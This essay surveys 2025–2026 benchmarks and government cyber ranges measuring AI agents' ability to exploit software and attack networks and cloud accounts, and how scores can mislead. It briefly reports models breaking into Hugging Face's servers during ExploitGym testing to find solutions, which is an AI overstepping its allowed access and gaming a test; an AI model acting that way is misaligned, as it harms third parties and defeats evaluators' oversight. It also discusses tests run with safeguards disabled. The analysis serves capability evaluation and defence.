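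Attackers may soon not need access to the most restricted models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined models that anyone can download, run and modify. The best of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, less than seven months after that model's release. A run with 100 million tokens cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain such a long plan.

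The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which particularly favours agents. An agent needs to make mistakes to learn from feedback, and here it can make as many as its budget allows. It also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once given network access.

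### What Zero Energy adds

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range meant to last, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for the same model, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

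The agents had only the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. According to Help Net Security's description of AISI's technical report, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It goes well beyond correcting a name after an error message, because the agents produced the information they needed when the environment didn't provide it.

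The success rate is also hard to attribute to luck. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's only unfinished run ended because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. By the Wilson method, 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate of 76% or higher. On this cyber range, at least, it would be wrong to call the newest agents unreliable.

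The set-up gave the agents some help. A configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so public versions might have refused the task. The network's machines ran automated protection, but one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. In the passage Mathur quotes, AISI says a real attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any defenders.

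The Zero Energy range has no cloud environment, which is its most important limitation as evidence about cloud attacks. All of its systems run on the company's own premises, without the cloud identity services that most organisations now use, and Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling such a network "unusual today". The range therefore doesn't test agents against the permission rules, changing services and account-specific names that can make generated code fail in a cloud. Zealot did face a real provider's permission rules, but Unit 42 published no success rate for it. Neither result shows how often a current agent would succeed in an unfamiliar cloud account.

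Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

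Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test from September 2026, found a similar limit. The model averaged 100% on individual challenges that simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. It scored 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for the older model, and none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. Avoiding detection may be hard to improve by trial and error, because an alarm that alerts a defender usually doesn't notify the agent that set it off.

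## The view that benchmark scores measure something other than attack capability

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra excelled at individual challenges but failed against fully hardened targets. Supporters of either of the previous two views could cite this result, but researchers who study security tests see a score as a combined measure of the model, its tools and the test conditions, and changing the conditions can change it substantially. Lee and Brumley similarly warn readers not to treat scores on their own benchmark, ExploitBench, as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

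### Help that an attacker may not get

Benchmark tasks must be solvable, repeatable and gradable by a program, which usually makes them easier than real attacks. In raesene's *Pentest Tests* (2026), agents attack small installations of Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run applications in the cloud. Each installation contains a specific misconfiguration, and the agent has 15 minutes to obtain a particular secret key.

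The agent therefore knows that a weakness exists, that it is attacking the right system, and what counts as finishing. Because it knows a solution exists, it should keep trying until the time runs out. An attacker in an unfamiliar account has to decide when to give up, and may spend days on an account that has no weakness.

Benchmark designers also prepare the test environment. In ExploitBench, the agent gets several working builds of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with debugging tools. In ExploitGym, the agent can reset the target to a clean state after a failed attempt. A real service that crashes may stay down, and its owner may investigate.

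Some of this help is realistic, though. When developers of an open-source program publish a fix, anyone can study it to find the flaw and attack people who have not yet updated. ExploitBench imitates this situation by showing agents the fix. Lee and Brumley point out that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, so the task resembles work that people do for money.

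An opponent is harder to include in a benchmark. CAIBench, a 2025 collection of security tests, combines knowledge questions with contests in which teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. It reports success rates of about 70% on the questions but only 20% to 40% in multi-step scenarios with an opponent. The drop fits the idea that knowing about security differs from being able to attack, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an opponent, because the contests also require many steps in a row and guessing earns 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options.

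After reviewing 19 papers, Happe and Cito similarly warn that capture-the-flag tasks may not represent professional penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems. They also call for baselines, which are scores from a simpler alternative on the same task. The script that always answers "no" is one such alternative, and it would have outscored GPT-4 on Netskope's physical computer.

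### Causing a crash and gaining control

Scores on *CyberGym* (2025) are easy to misread. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in 188 software projects. In the standard version, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the program's source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. An input passes if it crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one (Ding and Wu, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, 2026).

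The best score in the original paper was about 20%. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 83% with one try at each task, up from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. This means that Mythos Preview reproduced more than four in five known flaws, but it doesn't show that the model can break into four in five programs.

ExploitGym begins roughly where CyberGym ends. The agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges, then retrieve a secret as proof. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (17.5%), with two hours for each and the standard protections off. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120.

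Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the same figure of 157 for Mythos Preview in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They work at Anthropic, which ran those trials.

The two percentages come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them only roughly measures how much harder exploitation is. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 378 concern V8 or the Linux kernel. The other 520 concern ordinary programs and come mainly from CyberGym. Mythos Preview succeeded on 107 of these (21%), so the choice of programs explains little of the gap.

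Some crashes in CyberGym happen only because its programs contain extra checks that stop them at the first memory error, even one that would go unnoticed in normal use. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the programs without these checks so that exploits could get past the first error. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit. Nobody has a working exploit for every task, so the highest attainable score is unknown. If only half the tasks had a solution, Mythos Preview would have solved 35% of the solvable ones.

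### The steps in between

ExploitBench avoids some of these problems by grading progress on a single program, with the standard protections left on. It groups sixteen abilities into five tiers. Two abilities concern reaching the faulty code, three concern triggering the flaw, and four concern control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain any damage. Five concern getting information or control outside the sandbox, and the last two concern taking over the program.

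The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws a model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Got outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
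| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5's one success at running its own code came when Lee and Brumley used it with Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. For the results in the table, every model ran with the same plain agent software.

A test that stopped at the third column would have put GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos Preview, and CyberGym was almost exactly such a test. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on it, only about a point behind Mythos Preview, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Epoch AI thinks that scores near the maximum hid a real difference between the two models until harder benchmarks appeared. Newer models show the same pattern. In Anthropic's own evaluation, Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos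 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short*.

Average scores can also hide the difference between partial progress and a full takeover of the program. According to Epoch AI, the main figure on ExploitBench's public leaderboard is the average share of the sixteen abilities that a model shows on each flaw. A model that showed fourteen of them on every flaw, but never took over the program, would score 87.5%. In May 2026, The Decoder reported averages of 9.90 abilities for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, less than a twofold gap. But Mythos Preview had reached the highest tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two.

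By September 2026, ExploitBench could no longer show whether new models were better than the best existing ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. OpenAI tested its models without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users.

Even a test of full exploitation can make a model's skill look broader than it is. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and ran five trials from each, with several of the browser's protections missing. Almost every successful trial used the same two flaws, whichever crashes it started from. The 250 trials therefore provide much less information than trials on 250 separate flaws would. But choosing the most promising flaw is a useful skill for an attacker. Mythos Preview also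 still beat the older models when Anthropic removed both flaws from the test.

### Solutions in the training text

Most of these tasks use known flaws that have already been fixed. Descriptions, fixes and sometimes whole exploits may have been public before a model's training ended, so the model may only have to reproduce a solution from its training data. Researchers call this contamination.

Lee and Brumley's grader uses fresh random values, so an exploit with fixed values copied from a published one should fail. This makes simple copying useless for most of the higher abilities. In the main comparison, 429 submissions contained such fixed values and received no credit for them. The models seemed to recall general techniques, much as a human expert would, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

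OpenAI was worried enough about contamination to build a second test, "ExploitBench (June–August 2026)", from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

Differences in scoring, rather than contamination, may explain much of the fall from 100% to 39%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that Astra's 100% combines the abilities it demonstrated over five attempts at each flaw. On the newer set, 39.0% of 20 flaws would be 7.8 flaws, so that score must be an average over repeated attempts or include partial credit. If each attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92), even without contamination.

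The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 25%, compared with 78.5% on the original benchmark. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could partial credit on the original benchmark or harder flaws in the new set. OpenAI's published scores aren't detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations. Socket adds that OpenAI warns that scores may be inflated, and that in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

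Contamination seems to matter less for ranking models. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 21.5 points on the old flaws and by 33.5 on the new ones.

Repeating published exploits also can't explain every success. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The real exploits became public only after the training text of every tested model had ended, so the models could not have been repeating them. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 flaws in simulation, with eight tries at each. However, Anthropic helped develop the test and ran it on its own models, and smart contracts are very different from cloud accounts.

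### Scores that are too low

So far, the complaints suggest that scores flatter the models. Researchers have found about as many reasons why a score might be too low.

Safeguards affect the scores most. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's programme for approved security researchers, which switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. When they turned the filters back on and used their ordinary instructions, the model's successes fell from 120 to zero. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. Zero is a fair estimate of what an attacker with a normal account would achieve by simply asking, and 120 is a better estimate of what the model could do for someone with unfiltered access.

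Comparisons between companies can mix the two kinds of access. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* warns that the Claude scores for ExploitGym in OpenAI's table do not come from the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1. Models also learn to refuse in training, so switching off filters doesn't remove every refusal. GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks, which count against its score just as failed exploits do.

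Other models stop trying too early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 often judged early on that the flaw was unexploitable, and it spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Its low score may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill.

Time limits also affect scores, though only for models that can use the extra time. With six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks and showed no clear sign of levelling off, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. A short limit can therefore make two models look more alike than they are. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter post, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 at two hours but had fallen behind at six hours.

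The effect of the surrounding software is harder to predict, because the same change can raise one model's score and lower another's. Lee and Brumley repeated their test with automatic prompts that told a model to continue when it stopped early, or to finish when it was running out of turns. Software sends these prompts, although The Decoder described them as human hints. With the prompts, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8, down from 16, partly because more runs ended early with technical failures.

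Scoring rules can also exclude successful attacks. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but 69 of those successes didn't count because it had used a different flaw from the assigned one. The rule makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but an attacker would have no reason to care which flaw worked.

Some benchmark tasks also contain errors. Ding and Wu audited all 1,507 CyberGym tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338, or 22.4%. In 205 of these, the supposedly repaired version still had a flaw that matched the description. An agent could do what the description required and still fail, because an input must crash only the faulty version to pass, and its input would crash both. They also examined a full run by GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, in which 1,435 final inputs crashed the faulty version. Of these, 1,286 passed and 149 failed because they also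 crashed the repaired version. Some of the 149 may have been correct, though the rule also lets some wrong inputs pass. Language models did most of the auditing and experts settled disagreements, so the exact counts are uncertain.

### Could any score count as evidence?

People who hold this view can attribute a high score to the help the agent received and a low one to refusals or a short time limit. If they always do this, no result could change their minds, and they would have no grounds for calling attackers weak or strong. The view is more useful when they name a condition that a test leaves out and predict the effect of adding it.

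Wang and colleagues repeated the tasks that each model had solved, this time with standard protections on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. This supports the claim that the original scores depended heavily on the protections being off. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because models don't succeed every time they repeat a task. In ExploitBench, for example, on the flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically did so in two of three runs. Wang and colleagues report no repeat with the protections still off, so the effect of the protections alone is unclear.

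The newest agents succeeded consistently on Zero Energy, the British government's hardest range, although its designers had planted no route to the goal. This result is evidence against critics who said that agents succeed only where designers plant weaknesses. The remaining objections, about the missing security team and cloud services, are narrower.

A single genuine success on a benchmark shows that a system can do the task under the conditions of the test, but a failure may come from a refusal, a short time limit or a broken task. Benchmarks are therefore better for showing that models can do something than for estimating how often they would do it elsewhere. Models can also show real ability even when their score is worthless. OpenAI disclosed that its models, while being tested on ExploitGym, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for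 the solutions.

A more convincing test would remove several kinds of help at once. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) removes one by making the agent find the flaw itself before triggering and repairing it in each of 920 tasks, but it still provides the source code and a prepared machine. For cloud attacks, a fair test would need accounts set up as real customers set them up, including some with no usable weakness, and a team that responds to alarms. CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench all test software flaws on machines that the researchers prepared, and none includes a cloud account whose permission rules could block a correct request.

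## Whether code that works in a test works in another environment

People who think generated code is unreliable expect attack code that works in a test to break in a different environment, while people who trust newer agents expect the agents to adapt. Critics of benchmarks say a test on one fixed set-up can't show which will happen.

A finished script works in a new environment only if every assumption in it still holds there. An agent can inspect the environment before it writes any code, so only its general skill has to carry over. A script could therefore fail in a cloud account that gives an agent little trouble.

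### How a working script breaks

Suppose a town library has a script that reads the day's loans from a database every night, charts them and posts the chart on the library's website. The script works on the programmer's laptop, so she copies it to a rented cloud machine.

The rented machine may lack the charting library that the laptop had, in which case the script stops with an error that names the library. If the machine has a newer version of the library, an option the script uses may have a different name. The newer version may also read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, so that the script finishes without an error but draws the wrong chart.

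If a language model wrote the script without seeing the database, the script might query a table called "daily_loans" when the real one is called "circulation". It might also import a software library that doesn't exist. A later section covers a real intrusion that involved invented account numbers.

Permission problems and network problems are easy to confuse, because both can keep the script from its data. If the rented machine's identity has no permission to read the database, the script normally gets a clear refusal. But if the database accepts connections only from inside the library's building, the request may get no answer, and the script waits until it times out, which looks much like a slow or broken server.

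Some cloud services stop any job that runs beyond a set time. The script may need two minutes to process one day's loans and an hour to process ten years of them, so it passes a test on a small sample but is stopped before it finishes the full records. Location also matters. Providers offer different services in different regions, and rented machines are often set to universal time. If the library is in California, a job that runs on such a machine in the evening, California time, will look up tomorrow's loans instead of today's.

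The hardest failures to trace come from the interaction of several parts that each work correctly. For example, the database might add the day's loans at two in the morning, an hour after the script has run, and the website might show visitors a stored copy of each page for a day. The chart would then always be out of date, even though each part would pass a test on its own.

### What happens to harmless cloud code

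Attack code may fail in a cloud because the model refused or because a defender responded. Neither can be the reason when ordinary cloud code fails. Many customers write what engineers call infrastructure as code. They describe the machines, storage and permissions they want in a text file, and a tool such as Terraform sends the requests that create them.

A well-formed Terraform file can still be useless. After checking the file's grammar and settings, Terraform has to plan what to create or change. The provider must then accept the requests, and the result must be what the customer wanted. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that checks generated files for another tool, AWS's CloudFormation, in a similar order and ends by deploying them on AWS. Any error goes back to the model for another try. Most earlier systems stopped once the settings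 looked valid, so they couldn't detect a missing permission or a region without spare machines.

*Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which feedback of this kind raised the share of files that deployed, but files matched the user's intent and met security rules far less often than they deployed. That makes sense, because a provider rejects a machine type that doesn't exist but can't detect that the customer meant a storage area to be private.

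Even a benchmark's reference solutions can fail when they are rerun. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reran the reference scripts of IaC-Eval, a benchmark of hand-written infrastructure tasks. Terraform's first stage, which fetches the software a script needs, succeeded for 89% of the scripts, but only 59% got through planning. About a third of the scripts that passed the first stage therefore failed before Terraform tried to create anything. Some failures came from missing packages, as expected when software changes around a script, but others came from syntax errors, so some of the scripts may never have worked.

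Scores for generated files depend heavily on which files are counted. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) runs its security checks only on files that pass Terraform's validation. If a model wrote a hundred files, of which ten were valid and nine of those were secure, it would get a 90% security rate, although only nine of the hundred files were usable. The study also ran its planning stage with fixed versions of Terraform and the AWS software, which removes one of the most common reasons code breaks.

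*SWE-InfraBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether code does what someone asked. A model edits an existing infrastructure project, and small test programs check that the right resources exist, have the right permissions and work together. The model can also look up names in the project instead of guessing them.

*DeployBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can build a suitable environment for a program when software is missing, but not whether finished code still works in another environment. It gives agents a fresh Google Cloud machine, asks them to install a piece of research software, and uses hidden scripts to check whether the installation works. The agents can't use Docker, a tool that packages a program with its libraries, and the machines for some tasks have a graphics processor without its drivers.

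In these studies, some harmless code also passes the grammar check but doesn't work, so refusals and defenders probably don't explain the whole gap. Attackers probably have a harder time because they can't add permissions the code lacks, as the account's owner can.

### How often people get a published exploit to work

Exploits written by people also break in unfamiliar set-ups, so failure rates for language models need to be compared with those for people. *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, published by Mu, Cuevas and colleagues in 2018, describes how five experienced analysts tried to reproduce 368 publicly reported flaws in Linux software. The work took 3,600 hours, or almost ten per flaw. At first the analysts followed only the published instructions, so that the results would reflect the reports and not their own skill.

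Analysts working from a single report on a popular security forum could reproduce the flaw in only 4.5% to 43.8% of cases. They then combined all the references for each flaw and filled the gaps with sensible defaults, such as a version of Linux from the year of the report. This raised the rate to 54.9%, and manual debugging raised it to 95.9%.

Details of how to install and configure the program were missing most often, for more than 87% of the flaws, but this did the least harm because the defaults often worked. Missing instructions for triggering the flaw (26.4%) or a missing proof of concept (11.7%) caused more trouble. The analysts also had little information to help them find the problem when a program failed to crash, and agents face the same difficulty.

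A newer study, *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found much the same for a wider range of flaws. Eight participants tried to reproduce 150 flaws of 32 types from published reports, and directly reproduced 42 of them (28.0%). The main obstacles were setting up the environment and gaps in the reports. The rate rose to 78.7% when they had extra help, which included a language model that suggested missing details and diagnosed errors.

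It is therefore normal for code to fail on its first run in a new environment, whoever wrote it. But the high final success rates don't show that attackers could do as well, because the analysts could install the exact vulnerable version of a program and choose settings that suited the exploit. An attacker has to adapt the exploit to whatever the target is running, and debugging won't help if the owner has installed the patched version.

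### Single flaws and larger networks

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents that can exploit an isolated flaw can still do so in a larger setting. The benchmark starts with 17 known flaws in web software, each on a separate, isolated machine. It reuses some of these flaws in seven groups of services that run side by side, and in five chains where an agent must break into one machine to reach the next. Three more tasks put a simple flaw behind an up-to-date web application firewall, a program that blocks requests that look like attacks.

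The October 2025 paper tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B. The researchers chose smaller versions of some models because of cost, so these weren't the strongest available even then.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) includes a follow-up on ten newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2, Doubao Seed 1.8 and Seed-OSS-36B. In both rounds, an agent had up to five attempts at each task and needed only one success.

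| Model | Isolated flaws | Groups of services | Chains | Behind a firewall | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (October 2025) | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% | 0.241 |
| GPT-5 mini (October 2025) | 35% | 26% | 32% | 0% | 0.185 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2026) | 59% | 37% | 13% | 33% | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 (February 2026) | 41% | 37% | 7% | 33% | 0.280 |

Isolated and defended flaws each make up 20% of the overall score, and groups and chains each make up 30%. Both reports describe every task as a pass or a fail, but no number of passes out of seven gives the 26% score for groups. That figure matches 5 of the 19 flaws in the groups, and the 27% score for chains matches 4 of their 15 flaws. The scores therefore seem to count individual flaws, so an agent could score above zero on chains without completing one.

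Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With the stated weights, GPT-5 mini's four scores add up to 0.244, not the published 0.185, which would put it slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A more important conflict is in the February results. The text says that no model got past a firewall, but the table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax M2.1 succeeding at one of the three tasks, and their overall scores add up only if those successes are counted. It is therefore unclear whether any model got past an up-to-date defence.

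Both reports conclude that agents miss flaws when harmless services surround them, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The October paper's example is a flaw that several models exploited in isolation but none exploited in a group, yet the paper's appendix lists every service in that group as flawed. Only two of the seven groups contain harmless services. Scores are lower for groups than for isolated flaws (37% versus 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but the cause could be having several targets at once. Some flaws also appear in more than one group, so the two sets of scores weight the flaws differently.

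The rise from 0.241 to 0.335 is an imperfect measure of the models' progress because the two rounds used different agent programs. The October scores came from the researchers' own agent, while the February round used CAI, an existing one. The researchers' agent had outscored CAI by 65.2% overall when both used the same model. If the newer models ran on the weaker agent, the comparison understates their improvement.

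The finding on chains is now out of date. In the February test, the best agents broke into the first machine and then stalled. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra has since completed another, Zero Energy. However, those ranges don't repeat the firewall tasks, and Astra still failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

The earlier weakness was partly due to limited context. Qwen3-32B could process only about 32,000 tokens at a time and DeepSeek V3 about 64,000, too few to hold the record of a long attack. Neither model exploited any flaw in the groups or chains.

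### Flaws that lie between programs

A cloud application usually consists of many services that pass messages to each other, and a flaw can arise when two services interpret the same data differently. For example, two servers may place the end of one message and the start of the next at different points. *ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 80 small networks with flaws of this kind, all built in containers on local machines. The agents never see the programs' source code.

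Each network comes with three levels of information. At the most detailed level, the agent gets a description of the flaw and step-by-step guidance, as if it were following a published report. At the second, it learns how the flaw works and how the parts connect, but has to work out the steps itself. At the third, it gets only its access points, the effect it must achieve, and the rules and limits.

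The table shows in how many of the 80 networks each model succeeded.

| Model | With step-by-step guidance | With the flaw and layout explained | With only access and a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 28 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 20 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 19 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21 | 17 | 7 |

Even with full guidance, the best model failed in more than half of the networks. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to the human studies, where analysts also had a written account and an unfamiliar set-up. The rates aren't directly comparable because the flaws differ, but models from 2026 still had trouble turning a description into something that worked.

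The last column isn't enough to rank the models, because their scores are close together and each model has only one result per network at each level. The drop from the first column to the last is much too large to be chance, at least for the stronger models. But the drop reflects two difficulties, because an agent without guidance has to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

Results also varied with the type of service. Six networks involved content delivery systems, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors. None of the five models succeeded on any of these when given only access and a goal, although Claude Opus 4.8 had succeeded on half of them with guidance. Qwen3.8-Max succeeded without guidance on three of four networks involving shared login systems. With so few networks of each type, one more success would change these rates a lot.

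Miao and colleagues repeated runs spoiled by tool errors or test environment failures. This is fair for comparing models, but it removes some of the problems an attacker would face in practice. They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or any Mythos model, so the strongest agents might do better.

### A working office network

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) included more of these difficulties. They built an isolated Windows office network with several machines, security software and a shared login system. An agent started with access to one machine and had to read a protected file on another. One scenario had nine steps, and the other, which required more moves between machines, had ten.

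With a plan written by an expert, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 completed all nine steps of the simpler scenario. Gemini 3 Pro completed three and DeepSeek V3.2 completed one. In the harder scenario, the two Claude models completed six of the ten steps, GPT-5.1 completed five and Gemini 3 Pro completed four. Completing every step of one scenario therefore did not reliably predict how a model would do in the other, even though the network and the kind of help were the same.

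Mamun and colleagues also let agents write their own plans, but those scores are harder to interpret because each agent decided how many tasks to list. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 tasks. It did not obtain an administrator's login details, which its plan treated as necessary, but it reached the file another way.

Many of the failures resembled the library script's. An early setup task took four attempts in one run, because the target machine couldn't read the agent's first commands and then refused an action for lack of permission. Another task took nine attempts and 11 minutes. One agent tried to download a tool from an address that returned a "not found" error.

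The published figures come from the best of several runs, so typical performance was lower. However, the longest run in the simpler scenario used only about 1.25 million tokens, an eighth of the smaller budget in AISI's tests on The Last Ones. Agents in AISI's tests kept making progress with larger budgets, so more attempts might have overcome some of these failures.

### Agents in cloud accounts

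Two tests deal with the cloud directly. In one, the security company Wiz ran agents on 20 cloud challenges as part of a larger benchmark. According to Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, the challenges involve misconfigurations in AWS, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes. An agent has three tries at each challenge, with no time limit, and passes if it retrieves a hidden flag.

The results page of Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* lists a top cloud score of 40%, or 8 of 20 challenges, by Gemini 3 Pro with Google's own agent software. Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, the overall leader, solved 7, but a difference of one challenge is too small to show which is better. Gemini 3 Pro solved 6 challenges with Claude Code and 3 with another agent program, OpenCode, so the software around a model mattered at least as much as the choice between leading models.

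In Wiz's ranking, the top four entries all scored lowest on cloud tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90% on attacking APIs and 30% on cloud challenges. But nobody matched the categories for difficulty, so this doesn't prove that clouds are harder to attack. The agents couldn't look up a provider's current manuals because they had no internet access, which also suggests that they worked on simulated accounts. Wiz sells cloud security products, and the newest OpenAI model on its list is GPT-5.2.

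AISI tested agents on an account that nobody had prepared as an exercise. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week search for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform on AWS. The copy held no real data but had the same defences and alerts as the live platform. The assumed attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a machine and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

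The agents found that an ordinary user could combine five separate steps to reach other people's work without those people doing anything. One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the weakness, which they have since fixed. Zealot had also attacked a real provider's cloud, but its makers had planted the weaknesses it used.

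AISI's result is the best evidence that newer agents can work in the cloud, because the permission rules were real and the weaknesses were real mistakes. However, AISI gives no success rate, and the agents started inside the account. A fully automatic search and one in which a researcher approved each action both found the misconfiguration. The result also comes from a single platform, so it can't show how often other customers make similar mistakes.

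AISI also asked models to review the platform's source code without touching the live system. This produced the most reports of serious problems and the most false alarms. Some reported weaknesses weren't exploitable in practice, and others had a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. Code that looks vulnerable on its own may be safe in the environment where it runs.

A basic commercial alert system didn't flag any of the agents' activity, but a more advanced one detected unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities.

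### Which causes stronger models have reduced

Stronger agents have improved most on failures that produce a useful error, such as a missing library, a changed version or an invented name. They are also much better at long attacks.

Language models have probably improved at finding a weakness without being told where it is, since AISI's agents did so in a real cloud platform. But in ProtoArena, agents succeeded in only 7 to 10 of 80 networks when they had to work out for themselves how several programs interacted. Agents also still struggle with failures that produce no error, and when they fix harmless cloud files until the files deploy, they still often get the user's intention wrong.

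There is almost no evidence on the effects of regional differences and time limits. None of these tests ran the same attack in several regions or under several time limits, and none took finished attack code that worked in one cloud account and ran it unchanged in others. The closest test is still Netskope's comparison of a cloud desktop with other machines, which used a narrow task and old models. Malware that carries its code with it could therefore be much less dependable than an agent working in a single account, and current scores wouldn't show the difference.

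Permissions and network barriers remain obstacles even when the model improves, because they are part of the target environment. A better model can only search more thoroughly for a mistake in how the owner set them up. AISI's platform had such a mistake, and exploiting it took five steps.

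## Whether a reported success is a real one

Attack code that fails in a second environment sometimes didn't work in the first one either. A false success is a run reported as successful although it never exploited the intended flaw. If false successes are common, models look more capable than they are. False successes also mislead anyone who acts on an agent's report without being able to check it.

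### How a test can pass without finding anything

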